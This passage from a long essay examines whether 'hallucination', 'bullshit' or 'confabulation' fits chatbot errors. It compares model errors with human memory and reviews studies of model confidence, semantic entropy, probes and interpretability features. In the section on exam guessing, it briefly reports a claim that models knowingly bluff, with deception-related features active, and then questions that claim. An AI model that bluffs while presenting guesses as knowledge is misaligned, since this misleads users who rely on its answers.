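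His rebuttal is partly semantic and partly practical. In the semantic part, he argues that the Frankfurt-style critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and he draws on philosophical theories of function. Function is a sensible target, since Hicks and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's function to explain why it bullshits and a rock doesn't. One of the theories he uses is Larry Wright's from 1973, which defines a thing's function as roughly the effect that explains why it is there. By that test, accuracy may well be part of an assistant's function if developers trained it, and customers kept paying for it, partly because its answers were right.

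Routledge presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education. He thinks it undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI does there, and hides opportunities both in the technology and in the reforms that teaching needs anyway. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article for general readers, Routledge (2025) makes the same complaint as the lawyer, but with students in mind. He still wants critical vocabulary, and calls for memorable concepts that pick out specific kinds of bad output or use, "not blanket moral judgements".

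### Neither word, or "confabulation"

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry would give up both "hallucination" and "bullshit". They treat the words as metaphors that use the familiar human mind to explain something less familiar. They say such a metaphor can fail because the two things are too unlike, because no workable mapping connects their parts, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear.

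They argue that "hallucination" fails in all of these ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations include and what causes them. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations also happen in perception, whereas a chatbot's mistakes happen in producing language, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

The point about consciousness would also rule out successful metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry mention "I'm a little rusty today", which works even though minds can't rust. The mismatch between perception and action is more serious because it affects what people expect. Someone who believes that a chatbot has misperceived something will look for a faulty input, but there was nothing wrong with the birthday questions.

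Other writers have proposed "confabulation" as a replacement. Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica in 2023 that the word was imperfect but fitted better than "hallucination", because a chatbot fills gaps with plausible material, as a person who confabulates does. The psychologist Gregg Henriques made a similar case in Psychology Today the following year. Pantsar and Fabry reply that "confabulation" has as many meanings as "hallucination". They add that if it means specifically a false memory, it concerns events in a person's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have.

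They quote a definition of this kind of confabulation from the philosopher Sarah Robins, but it makes the word look better than they allow. According to Robins, a person confabulates when what she seems to remember has no relation to any event in her past, and any resemblance to a real event is "entirely coincidental". A confabulation can therefore be true. If the training text replaces the personal past, the birthday guessed correctly by luck is a confabulation and Canberra isn't, a distinction that neither definition of "hallucination" made.

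The word still wouldn't cover every error. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the letters were in the prompt, so it doesn't seem to have been filling a gap in memory. The word may also be getting less popular. Pantsar and Fabry counted it among the three most popular metaphors in 2024, but the abstract of the later version of their paper, in the journal *Synthese*, lists only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting". They ask what anyone would lose by dropping mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes altogether. For plain factual errors, we would probably lose little, since "false" and "invented" are clear.

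### What the broad use is for, and whether "unverified" would do

Defenders of the broad use can accept most of this and still say that the narrow use misleads people. ADSEI's *Hallucinations all the way down*, an essay from an Australian organisation for data science education, begins with the author's frustration at hearing that chatbots "sometimes" hallucinate. A friend had used one to find a gluten-free restaurant in London, and they ended up at a place where only some of the alcohol was gluten-free. Glassner made a similar complaint. On this view, people who learned that every answer comes from the same process would stop treating errors as rare faults and start checking.

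The warning is a good one, but using the word so broadly doesn't reliably get it across. Times Higher Education, a specialist publication, reported that "ChatGPT is bullshit" proposed a new name for the "outright falsehoods" that AI often generates, even though Hicks and colleagues had applied the name to true output as well. Readers had already opened the paper more than 400,000 times by then. Anyone who calls all output hallucination can expect people to make the same mistake, or to conclude that all of it is false.

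"Unverified" would be a better word for teaching. It applies to every closed-book answer, including the true ones, so it doesn't suggest that errors are rare. It implies nothing about perception or intentions. It also still separates some answers from others, because an answer stops being unverified once somebody has checked it properly. And it makes the next step clear, which is to check. The friend in London could have rung the restaurant. The lawyer could call all five of her cases unverified until she had looked them up, and then call the fifth one invented.

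Like "hallucination" in the broad sense, though, "unverified" doesn't separate the Canberra answer from the lucky birthday guess before anyone has checked them. People can also drop the label too early if they mistake a link for verification, as the glue recipe shows, so the reader has to ask who checked the answer and against what. The label also doesn't explain why a chatbot needs more checking than an encyclopaedia, since an encyclopaedia entry that she hasn't checked is unverified for her too. She would need to know how often each of them is wrong, and on what sort of question.

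## The objection that people answering from memory would hallucinate too

Most people who can name the capital of Australia have never been to Canberra. They learned the name from a book or a teacher, and they answer from memory. If a model that does the same is hallucinating, it is hard to see why these people aren't.

The objection can be set out in steps:

1. If no step in producing an answer compares it with the world, the answer is a hallucination.
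2. When a person answers a factual question from memory, no step compares the answer with the world.
3. So a person who answers from memory is hallucinating, even when the answer is right.

Few people would accept the conclusion, since it would make most of what anyone says about history, geography or last week's events a hallucination. The second premise seems true, so the first must be wrong or at least incomplete.

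The objection works only against people who hold the first premise. Bown comes closest to stating that premise when he demands a check against perception. Karpathy isn't committed to it. He was contrasting language models with search engines, so he could add without contradiction that people have hazy recollections too.

A defender could also accept that people answering from memory hallucinate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton comes close to this view, though he is defending the models. He says that confabulations are "exactly what people do", and that we do it all the time. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* quotes him and replies that human errors are very different. But if a pharmacist who gives a dose from memory is hallucinating too, "Chatbots hallucinate everything" is hardly a warning to the public.

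### Guessing in an exam

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is mainly about wrong answers. Alexander thinks models give them for the same reason he did at school. When he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, he filled in C. He never guessed on short-answer questions, although he reckons "Thomas Edison" would correctly answer one in ten questions about who invented something in American history. He never bluffed his way through an essay either. He makes up an example in which Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, people use cotton to make cheap gin, and the resulting drunkenness leads to Prohibition. He remembers a classmate who tried something like this in a presentation, and thinks embarrassment stops everyone else from doing it.

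Embarrassment doesn't stop a model from guessing. During training it predicts trillions of tokens, and even a wild guess is occasionally right, so Alexander thinks it learns to guess every time. He finds it more puzzling that chatbots sometimes don't hallucinate, which he attributes to post-training. He is arguing against people who treat hallucination as a bizarre failure that no normal mind would have.

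He has a good case against them, because students do bluff, but the analogy with students explains models' errors in general less well. Commenters objected to his claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, because training penalises a model for giving too little probability to the token that came next. Some errors, like DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the letter D, also don't look like guesses.

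A student who bluffs also knows that he is bluffing. Alexander believes the model does too, because researchers have seen features linked to deception become active while a model hallucinates. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted this, citing two brain-imaging papers, from 2001 and 2004, that reported different brain responses to true and false memories even when people were equally willing to endorse both. So a difference inside a brain or a network doesn't necessarily mean that the person or model knows something is false.

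Alexander also writes that a model "starts out hallucinating 100% of the time" before post-training lowers the rate. This is almost the claim that everything a model writes is a hallucination, limited to an early stage, and it seems too strong even there. A base model that has read thousands of sentences about Canberra has more information to draw on than a boy filling in C. To compare its right answers with a person's, we need to know how people remember things they did learn.

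### Memory and made-up reasons

In the 1930s the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people rebuild a memory each time instead of replaying a recording. When people retold an unfamiliar story for him, their versions drifted towards what was familiar to them. Later psychologists, among them James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, used lists of related words. After hearing words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. The mistake resembles a model's in one way, because the word people add fits the rest of the list.

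People also invent reasons for what they have done. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points to Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with patients whose brain halves had been surgically separated. Gazzaniga described the left half as an "interpreter" that made up explanations for actions the right half had started.

Healthy people do it too. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The total was still no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included swaps that people mentioned in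 a later interview.

Some participants then gave reasons that couldn't have been the real ones. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Raters scored all the explanations for detail, emotion and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between the two groups of explanations.

Johansson and colleagues wrote that, on a "radical reading" of their findings, confabulation might be the norm, and truthful reporting would be what needs an argument. That is very close to the universal claim, applied to people. But their findings don't fully support it. Some participants praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so their explanation must have come from the original choice. Although true and false reports looked alike to the raters, at least some of the true ones had the right cause.

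The experiment also concerns only people's reasons for a preference, which they may never have put into words before. Someone who fails to notice a swapped photograph may still be very good at recalling capital cities.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and describes perception itself as a "controlled hallucination". On this view, the brain constantly predicts what is causing the signals from the eyes and ears, and uses those signals to correct its predictions. Someone defending language models can argue that if even seeing a cup is a hallucination, the word is not much of a criticism. A critic can reply that the word "controlled" matters, because Weinberger's desert traveller will realise the oasis is false when he walks up to it and finds sand, while a closed-book model gets no such correction.

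The critic has the stronger argument about seeing. But when a woman in her kitchen recalls that Australia's capital is Canberra, her senses can't correct her either, because nothing she can see or hear shows whether she is right. Seth's idea distinguishes perception from imagination, so it doesn't cover recalling a capital, which is neither.

### What people have that a model may lack

Defenders of the universal claim can try to replace the first premise with a standard that people meet and models don't. This is hard to do for facts learned from books, because a person who learned something only from text is in much the same position as a model that did.

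One possible difference between people answering from memory and language models is that many human memories begin in perception. A man who says it rained this morning doesn't check as he speaks, but he got wet, and the rain caused his memory. This difference lies entirely in where the answer came from. It doesn't apply to most people who say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because they read it or were told it. It doesn't even apply to birthdays, because nobody remembers the date of their own birth. Adam Kalai, like everyone else, had to learn his from other people or from documents.

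A defender can reply that testimony is good enough if it goes back to someone who was there. That seems right, but then text may connect a model to that witness too. Whether it does is a separate dispute, and the appeal to perception can't settle it for book learning without also ruling out most of what an educated person knows.

People also have some sense of whether they know a thing before they can recall it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested this in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. When participants couldn't recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and their predictions were fairly accurate. Hart thought this sense was useful because memory sometimes fails to store or retrieve things. A person can use it to decide whether to keep searching or give up.

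The feeling of knowing operates when people answer, even if they learned the answer from a book. A quiz contestant can feel that she knows the capital of Mongolia without having been there. This makes the feeling of knowing a better reply to the objection than the appeal to perception. However, it is a check on her memory rather than on the facts about Mongolia. It can also mislead, as when someone is sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

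The feeling of knowing doesn't give a person answering from memory a direct view of what her memory contains. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argues that it comes from rules of thumb that work automatically and outside awareness. If it depends partly on how much related material comes to mind, its accuracy will depend partly on whether that material is accurate. Anyone who cites this feeling to defend the claim that everything a language model writes is a hallucination has stopped requiring a check against the world and is asking for an inner sign of reliability. Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer, in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that chatbots lack the self-monitoring that lets people catch their own mistakes and tell others about them. Researchers can test whether models have any substitute for this self-monitoring.

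A person who isn't sure can also look the answer up. This test concerns what can happen next, rather than the history of the answer or the moment of giving it. Book learning passes because anyone can open an atlas, but many chatbots can search the web. Oppenheimer told Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that if he had asked for the population of London, the AI would have searched the web and got it right. A person in an exam hall, meanwhile, can't look anything up. The ability to check therefore separates closed-book from open-book answering, with people and models in both groups, and it matters only if somebody uses it.

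The last candidate is responsibility. A colleague who invents a court case can lose her job, and she may have to face the client. That threat applies as she answers, whether she is recalling something she read or something she saw, which is why shame is so important in Alexander's essay. A model has no job to lose, but responsibility is mostly a reason to be careful. A witness who is answerable for her testimony can still make an honest mistake, and a pocket calculator gets sums right without being answerable for anything.

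### Similar errors, different causes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the comparison is confused. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Models have no intentions or emotional states, so most of that list doesn't apply to them. He says models make errors because they can't tell truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work. Like Glassner and Weinberger, he says a model's true and false output comes from the same process.

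Marcus is right that the same wrong sentence can have different causes, and the cause matters for fixing the error. A tired doctor's mistakes may stop after a night's sleep, but a model's mistakes need a different fix. He is also right that human failings don't excuse a machine's. He thinks artificial general intelligence should reason and plan reliably, and he sees no point in copying human weaknesses.

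Errors with different causes also come with different warning signs. Oppenheimer notes in Bittel's article that people have practised reading each other's confidence since birth. A furrowed brow or a slow reply suggests doubt. A chatbot gives fewer such cues, so its errors might be harder to catch even if it were wrong as often as a colleague.

None of this makes the first premise true. Marcus writes that models "NEVER fact-check what they say", which is no longer true of systems that search the web or run their own code. It is true of a model answering from memory alone, but it is also true of the woman in the kitchen. Of the human errors Marcus lists, the relevant one is misremembering. If all of a model's output were hallucination because the same process produces its true and false statements, we would have to ask whether remembering and misremembering also share a process. The word-list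 experiments suggest that they overlap a good deal. Marcus has a stronger argument in his claim that models can't tell truth from falsehood. If that were entirely true, a model should be no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Confidence in people and in models

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks and said how confident they were. In two of the studies, they predicted American football results and Oscar winners, which has little to do with memory. The other three used a drawing game and two sets of trivia questions.

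The researchers measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares how many answers someone expects to get right with how many are right. Discrimination is whether their confidence in individual answers is higher for the right ones. The discrimination score is roughly how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

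In the first trivia study, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The researchers ran each chatbot 100 times in January and February 2025.

| | Average right, out of 22 | Expected beforehand | Estimated afterwards | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
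| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have got 11 right on average, and people did barely better than that. They had almost nothing relevant to remember, so it isn't surprising that their confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. These questions are a poor test of the feeling of knowing, which is most useful when a person knows some of the answers and not others.

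In the drawing game, people had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 sketches showed. They got 12.4 right on average and scored 0.79 for discrimination. ChatGPT-4 got 12.5 right and scored 0.76. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Its discrimination score was still 0.74, though Cash and colleagues advise scepticism about that figure because Gemini had so few right answers to compare with its wrong ones.

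Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of calibration. The chatbots did better than people in 13, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. They also compared discrimination, which they calculated in two ways. The chatbots did better in 10 of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. Both groups tended to be overconfident.

People did have an advantage in learning from the task. After the drawing game, their estimates of their own scores became more accurate, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's became less accurate. Bittel overstates this by reporting that only the humans improved. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates also improved in both studies that included it, and people in the first trivia study came to expect that they would do worse than chance.

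Steyvers and Peters (2025) caution in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that the discrimination score tends to rise when the answers themselves get better. The five studies didn't correct for that, so a chatbot's confidence may seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than people's does partly because the chatbot's answers about baseball are more accurate. Steyvers and Peters also report that a model's token probabilities usually track its accuracy better than the confidence it states in words, which is the only kind the five studies measured.

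Some older results without a human comparison group look worse for the models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stated an average confidence of 76.1 per cent when they were right and 74.4 per cent when they were wrong. That gap is too small to be of much use to a doctor.

Newer models still have this trouble. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. On factual recall, the models were mostly confident about the same questions. Suppose one model has learned Kalai's birthday and another hasn't. If each could tell what it knew, only the first should be confident. Moran found that differences in confidence between models barely predicted which would do better, and didn't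 predict it at all once he allowed for some models being more confident overall. The models seem to estimate how hard a question is in general, not whether they know the answer.

Moran compares models only with one another, so the comparison doesn't show a contrast with people's feeling of knowing. People may also go partly by how hard a question looks. In the drawing game, largely the same words made people and ChatGPT confident, with a correlation of 0.88.

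*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular task, improved both calibration and discrimination, including on medical and legal questions outside the training set. But the gains depended on the form of the task. A model trained to rate its confidence in single answers didn't get better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026) concludes that models can monitor themselves with some success but that substantial gaps remain.

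Marcus's claim that models don't know truth from falsehood is too strong as a generalisation, because several chatbots' stated confidence did distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, at least somewhat. The claim that models are as reliable as people because people make things up too is also too strong. Nobody told the people or the chatbots the right answers during the main rounds of the drawing game or the trivia, so by the first premise they were all hallucinating. Yet people recognised about thirteen times as many sketches as Gemini did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat people at the baseball sort of trivia by nearly five questions in 22. The objection from human memory is enough to reject a standard that puts all of them in one category, but it gives no reason to expect them to be right equally often.

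## Whether true and false answers arise in the same way inside the model

The premise that one process produces a model's true and false answers is plainly true if it means that the same network does the same kind of arithmetic for every token. Geuter and Glassner deny any difference between true and false output, and they seem to mean the stronger claim that nothing inside the network differs between an answer the model has learned and one it makes up.

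The first reading doesn't imply the second. A shopkeeper might fill a column of prices with one formula, which copies the price from a supplier's list if the product is on it and otherwise enters the average for similar goods. The same formula produces every price, but only some prices come from the list. The formula's intermediate steps would show which ones, but the printed column wouldn't. Researchers can test the stronger reading because anyone with a copy of an open model can record its intermediate steps too.

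Researchers also have to decide which false answers to compare with the true ones. In the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group OATML complains that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error, and sees no reason to expect the same mechanism behind all of them. The choice matters because some errors are much easier to tell from correct answers than others.

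### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest test uses the model's own confidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that three models of the time assigned to their answers matched how often those answers were right. The paper's conclusion was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer, asked the same model whether that answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "True" as its self-assessment. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-false questions in a suitable format, and results were encouraging when models judged their own answers.

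They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability depended partly on the information available to the model, rising when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint towards solving a maths problem to the input.

If a model asked to mark its own answers gives "True" a higher probability after right answers than after wrong ones, then something in the computation must differ between the two cases. This counts against the stronger reading, that true and false answers arise in the same way, even though the model's marks are only more text from the same loop.

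The size of the difference depends on the model and the task. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but much less than people have. Small models from 2024 did little better than guessing on some tasks. In Moran's 2026 results, models mostly seemed to estimate how hard a question was in general, which suggests that newer models still have trouble telling what they in particular have learned.

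### Asking ten times

Another method measures how much a model's answers vary, rather than relying on what the model says about itself. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) aims to detect "confabulations", the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. In one example, a model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes a wrong one, though the instructions were the same.

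The method has three steps. The researchers draw ten answers to the same question. They then group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A second language model or a specialised program judges the implications. Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simplest version, which uses only the counts, the formula is

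H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine mean Canberra and one means Sydney, H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33 nats. If the model gives ten different birthdays for Adam Kalai, each has a share of 0.1 and H = ln 10, about 2.30 nats, the highest value possible for ten answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which would give H = ln 3, about 1.10 nats, the highest value possible for three.

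Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high entropy predicted wrong answers, using open models of various sizes and questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. They scored how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, as Cash and colleagues did for confidence, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy calculated over exact wordings scored 0.691, because it increases even when only the phrasing varies, and a version of the self-assessment method scored 0.698.

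They adapted the method to longer texts by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software broke the biographies into 150 factual claims, and a model wrote questions that each claim might have answered. GPT-4 then answered those questions from scratch, and they treated a claim as suspect when the answers disagreed. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

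The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

A more serious limitation is that a model can be wrong consistently, which is also a problem for Fowler's advice to repeat a question. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" included only two different numbers, so their entropy could be no higher than ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Someone who had learned that low entropy usually means a correct answer would trust those counts too much.

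Even so, a score of 0.790 is hard to reconcile with the idea that right and wrong answers arise in exactly the same way. The network puts most of its probability on one meaning for some questions and spreads it over many for others, and right answers come more often from the first kind of question. The score doesn't show how the network arrives at those probabilities, and finding that out requires examining its internal computation.

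### Reading the hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) reported in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that hidden states in the LLaMA family of open models differed between genuine and fabricated answers.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to investigate the difference between true and false answers. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the answer is right. To train one, the researchers collected a model's answers to questions with known solutions, marked each right or wrong, and adjusted the weights so that the probe's predictions matched the marks as closely as possible. They then tested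 the probe on answers that weren't in the training data.

They found that the probe's results depend on which token it reads. Earlier work had often used the last token of the question or of the reply. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. A signal was already present at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the reply went on, then became strongest at the answer.

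The scores below are for Mistral-7b-instruct, a small open assistant. They have the same scale as the semantic entropy scores.

| How Orgad and colleagues detected errors | Trivia | Common-sense reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

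On maths and common-sense reasoning, the model's own assessment was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but a probe on the same model separated them very well. So a network can contain information about its errors that its own assessment doesn't reflect.

Orgad and colleagues then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. The chosen answers were right more often than the model's usual answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question. The gains were large for questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, and for those where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one, perhaps because a mechanism that favours likely text overrides one that favours true text.

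That conclusion needs some care because the probe learned to identify right answers from examples that people or programs had already marked, and the network had no such marks while it was answering. As with the brain responses to false memories, a difference that an outsider can detect isn't necessarily one that the model itself detects or uses.

The probes also did badly on unfamiliar tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes did little better than a method that used only the model's output scores, so the results are weak evidence for a general signal of truth. The probes did carry over between tasks that needed similar skills, for instance from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have many "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness and no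 universal one.

Other researchers had already cast doubt on the more ambitious claims for probes. Orgad and colleagues cite several studies with mixed results on whether probes work beyond the data they were trained on, including Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's "Still no lie detector for language models" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). For example, if all the true statements in a training set were about famous cities and all the false ones were about obscure villages, a probe could classify every statement correctly by detecting fame. It would then label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true.

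These failures are good evidence against a single internal marker of truth that someone could read in any conversation. They are weaker evidence for the stronger claim that true and false answers don't differ at all inside the model. A difference that appears only for trivia would still count against that claim, provided it reflects whether the answer is true and not something else, such as how famous a city is.

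### Recognising a name

Probes show a difference, but they don't show whether the network uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the answers.

Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active "features", many of which people can interpret. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown names responded to the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

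To test whether these features affected the answers, the researchers turned them up. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 assistant 100 questions about unknown things, and it declined to answer some. When they turned up the feature for unknown names, it declined nearly all of them. The same change could make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the network so that it could no longer produce that feature, the assistant declined far fewer questions. Turning up the feature for known names made the assistant invent facts about a player called Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

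The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, yet those features controlled when the assistant declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. If so, the base model's internal state already differs between completing a sentence about Wilson Brown and completing one about LeBron James, even if it completes both just as fluently.

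In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", though it had no information about him. In the chat format, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers broke the network's activity into features and tracked which ones strengthened or weakened others. Some features, which they labelled "can't answer", were active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. An unfamiliar name made them more active. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan's activated other features that suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

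The researchers tested this account by turning up the "known answer" features while the model answered the question about Batkin. It then named seemingly random sports, including chess.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who made the universal claim famous, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a celebrated paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features that make the model decline. When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined. It had declined without this intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

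However, turning up the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than anything in the network's normal activity. Anthropic's researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. They studied only a handful of prompts in one model, so the Karpathy error shows how a made-up answer can arise, but not how often made-up answers arise that way.

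### Errors that look like recall

The Karpathy example suggests that some errors might look much like correct answers inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) looked for such errors systematically and found quite a few.

Their main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. In both cases the model draws on something it has learned about Obama, so the false answer is very different from a birthplace invented for someone it has learned nothing about.

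Cheang and colleagues gave two open models 12,293 sentences to complete, each with a checkable answer from the database Wikidata. For every wrong answer, they blocked the network from passing information from the subject's name to the point where it produced the answer, and measured how much the probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended heavily on the name. They called a wrong answer an "associated hallucination" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an "unassociated hallucination" if it wasn't.

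LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16 per cent of its errors were associated. That share rose to about 29 per cent for the most popular subjects, where the model got 52 per cent of the sentences right, made associated errors on 14 per cent and unassociated ones on 34 per cent.

When the researchers compared the three groups, correct answers and associated errors showed much the same flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. Their hidden states overlapped, and in both groups the network put most of its probability on a few possibilities. The hidden states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, and the probability was spread more widely.

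Detectors were better at separating correct answers from unassociated errors than from associated ones. A probe on the last hidden state scored 0.93 with unassociated errors but only 0.69 with associated errors. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 with unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, with associated errors.

An attempt to teach the model to decline questions ran into the same problem. After training on examples of unassociated errors, the model declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same share as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5 per cent).

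Correct answers and associated errors look alike partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the subject's name about as much as correct answers do. They acknowledge this, and point out that disrupting other parts of the network also affected the two groups similarly. They tested only short factual completions on fairly small models, and didn't ask the models to state their confidence. Even if they used a generous standard to pick out a few hundred errors, those errors would still be a problem for anyone trying to tell from a model's hidden states whether its answer is true.

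Cheang and colleagues' findings favor the universal claim more than most of the earlier evidence does, but they don't support it in its usual form. Geuter and Glassner's argument requires true and false answers to be alike in general, yet in LLaMA-3-8B, five out of six errors were fairly easy to tell from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues found that the model recalls something about the subject for some answers and not for others, and that false answers occur in both groups.

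True answers probably arise in more than one way too. Cheang and colleagues applied their test only to wrong answers and counted every right one as recall. But they set the threshold at the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must have depended less on the subject's name. A few of these may have been lucky guesses, such as an invented birthday that happened to be right. Being true shouldn't make a lucky guess look like recall inside the network. If so, the model computes the Canberra answer and the lucky birthday differently, at least in models like these, although neither definition of "hallucination" captured that distinction.

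### What the signals are signals of

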